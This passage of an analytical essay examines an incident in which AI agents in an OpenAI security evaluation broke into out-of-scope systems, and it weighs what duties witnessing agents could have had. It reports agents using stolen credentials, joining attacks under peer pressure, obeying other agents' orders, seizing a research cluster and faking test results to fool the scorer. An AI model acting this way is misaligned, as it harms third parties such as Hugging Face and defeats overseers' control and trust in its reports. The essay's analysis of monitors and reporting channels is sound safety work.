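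OpenAI quotes two more agents that "walked away". One called the attack "clearly unethical" and the other reasoned that "we should not" take part. A third posted on the board that it declined, apparently because the attack was off task and unethical. OpenAI offers this post as an example of agents that took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data, but in the post the agent only declines. Some of these may be the same agent.

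Other agents objected to part of the attack and carried on with the rest. One held a stolen key that could have shut down Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to shut them down, but it kept using stolen credentials. Another asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and a third agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). Judging by its name on the board, the third agent was the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials.

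Agents could also drop their doubts under pressure. One agent had reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Then another agent wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. A different agent admitted that the attack was outside the intended scope but concluded: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In a well-designed team, another agent's violation would trigger a duty to respond, but here agents used it as an excuse to continue.

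The search for agents that considered telling a person produced ten results, of which three to six were real, less than half a percent of the transcripts. According to the model that analysed them, some agents thought that reporting was not their task and others saw no way to do it. Some reported to the message board instead. One agent saw a private key in some logs and called for urgent containment, but it posted this on the board, where the agents responsible could read it.

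The agents could follow norms among themselves. For example, they used "HOLD" and "VETO" messages to protect shared work. One agent noticed that many others were ignoring a hold and decided to keep to it anyway, but the norm it obeyed came from the same group that was breaking the rules.

### What the agents' instructions covered

Wijk and colleagues report that each agent was instructed to use only one specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI describes the general instructions in its evaluations of research models as "lightweight" and "generic", while the instructions in its coding product encourage models to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. In preliminary tests after the incident, the product's instructions and surrounding software cut the tendency to break into out-of-scope systems to less than one percent of its previous level. The tests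 changed both at once, so they do not show how much the instructions alone helped.

Neither account includes the full instructions or mentions a rule for an agent that sees another agent break the rules. Such a rule may have existed, but it probably did not. One agent reasoned that the task did not instruct them to help each other, and another reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. OpenAI also relied on regimentation, in the form of isolation, so it had little reason to write rules about how the agents should treat one another.

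There is a similar gap for impossible tasks. An agent that kept to the specified vulnerability was bound to fail, and the accounts mention no instruction to stop or report a broken task. OpenAI now plans to reward models that identify such tasks, ask for clarification or stop safely.

### Duties the witnesses could have had

Neither investigation worked out what the agents that saw the violations should have done, so the duties below are analysis and not findings.

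| Duty | Trigger | What it would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | the agent's next step would go beyond its task | permission to leave the task unsolved, without a penalty for doing so |
| Refuse help | another agent asks for help with something the task does not authorise | a clear rule about whose instructions count |
| Preserve records | the agent sees signs of a serious violation | storage that agents can add to but not change |
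| Notify a named person | the same signs | a channel the violators do not control, and a person with the authority and the duty to act |

Stopping is the easiest of these, because it doesn't depend on anyone else. Refusing to help is harder when the request looks like an order. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 25 did so partly because another agent had given them a job or because of the division of labour, and 21 partly to help their peers. OpenAI had trained some of its models to work with other agents, so a general rule against helping them would have conflicted with that training. The rule would need to distinguish teammates that OpenAI had assigned from agents that had appeared on the board. OpenAI is now training models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

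Neither duty would have done much to protect Hugging Face, because one agent found the credentials and posted them, which was enough to let in hundreds of others. In terms of the computer room example, the system's resilience was close to 0, so the few agents that refused could not preserve the safety property by behaving well themselves.

Agents posted the Hugging Face credentials on the board about 19 hours before they first obtained data from one of Hugging Face's production servers. If a witness had told the right person when the credentials were posted, OpenAI might have stopped the run before the agents obtained the data.

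But the person must also respond. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Another team had seen an agent use a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not know about the board. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds. These steps form a backup duty for when the person fails too, and the automatic ending would not depend on anyone's compliance.

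The choice of reporting channel matters just as much. On the message board, any agent could post under another's name. By 13 July, the violators had administrator access to the service that hosted the board, and by 19 July they controlled an OpenAI research cluster and had obtained credentials for a security monitoring tool. A channel on the same infrastructure would not have been safe. Agents should be able to send reports but not read them, or they could turn the channel into another message board.

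The simplest way for agents to report violations might have been in their final answers, since every agent that finishes its task submits one. OpenAI would have needed a program to pick out the reports and forward them to a named person, because no person was reading tens of thousands of answers. Each report would also have needed checking, because violators might file false ones, as in the experiments on reporting.

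A monitor that reads the agents' reasoning could detect some violations that no agent reports, because the thought "this is malicious activity" would be enough to trigger an alert. OpenAI had such monitors but did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Falsified records make all of this harder. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent, contained results that agents had deliberately faked. The fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests meant to deceive the scorer, not people. More convincing fakes might have escaped notice. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the faked results in the transcripts, unless OpenAI means a different set of logs.

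A duty such as "if another agent's log shows a forbidden action, notify a person" is unreliable, because a false log can hide a violation or make a compliant agent look guilty. An agent that witnesses a violation can rely more on what it encounters directly, such as a request to use stolen credentials. The threshold for notifying a person should probably be reasonable suspicion, as in the EU AI Act's rule on notified bodies. The agent that refused to join had concluded only that the other agent "probably" controlled the account.

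An agent also can't secure the evidence on its own if others can tamper with the copy it saves. Its duty to preserve records would mostly mean not altering or deleting anything, and reporting what it saw. OpenAI would be responsible for keeping a copy that no agent can change.
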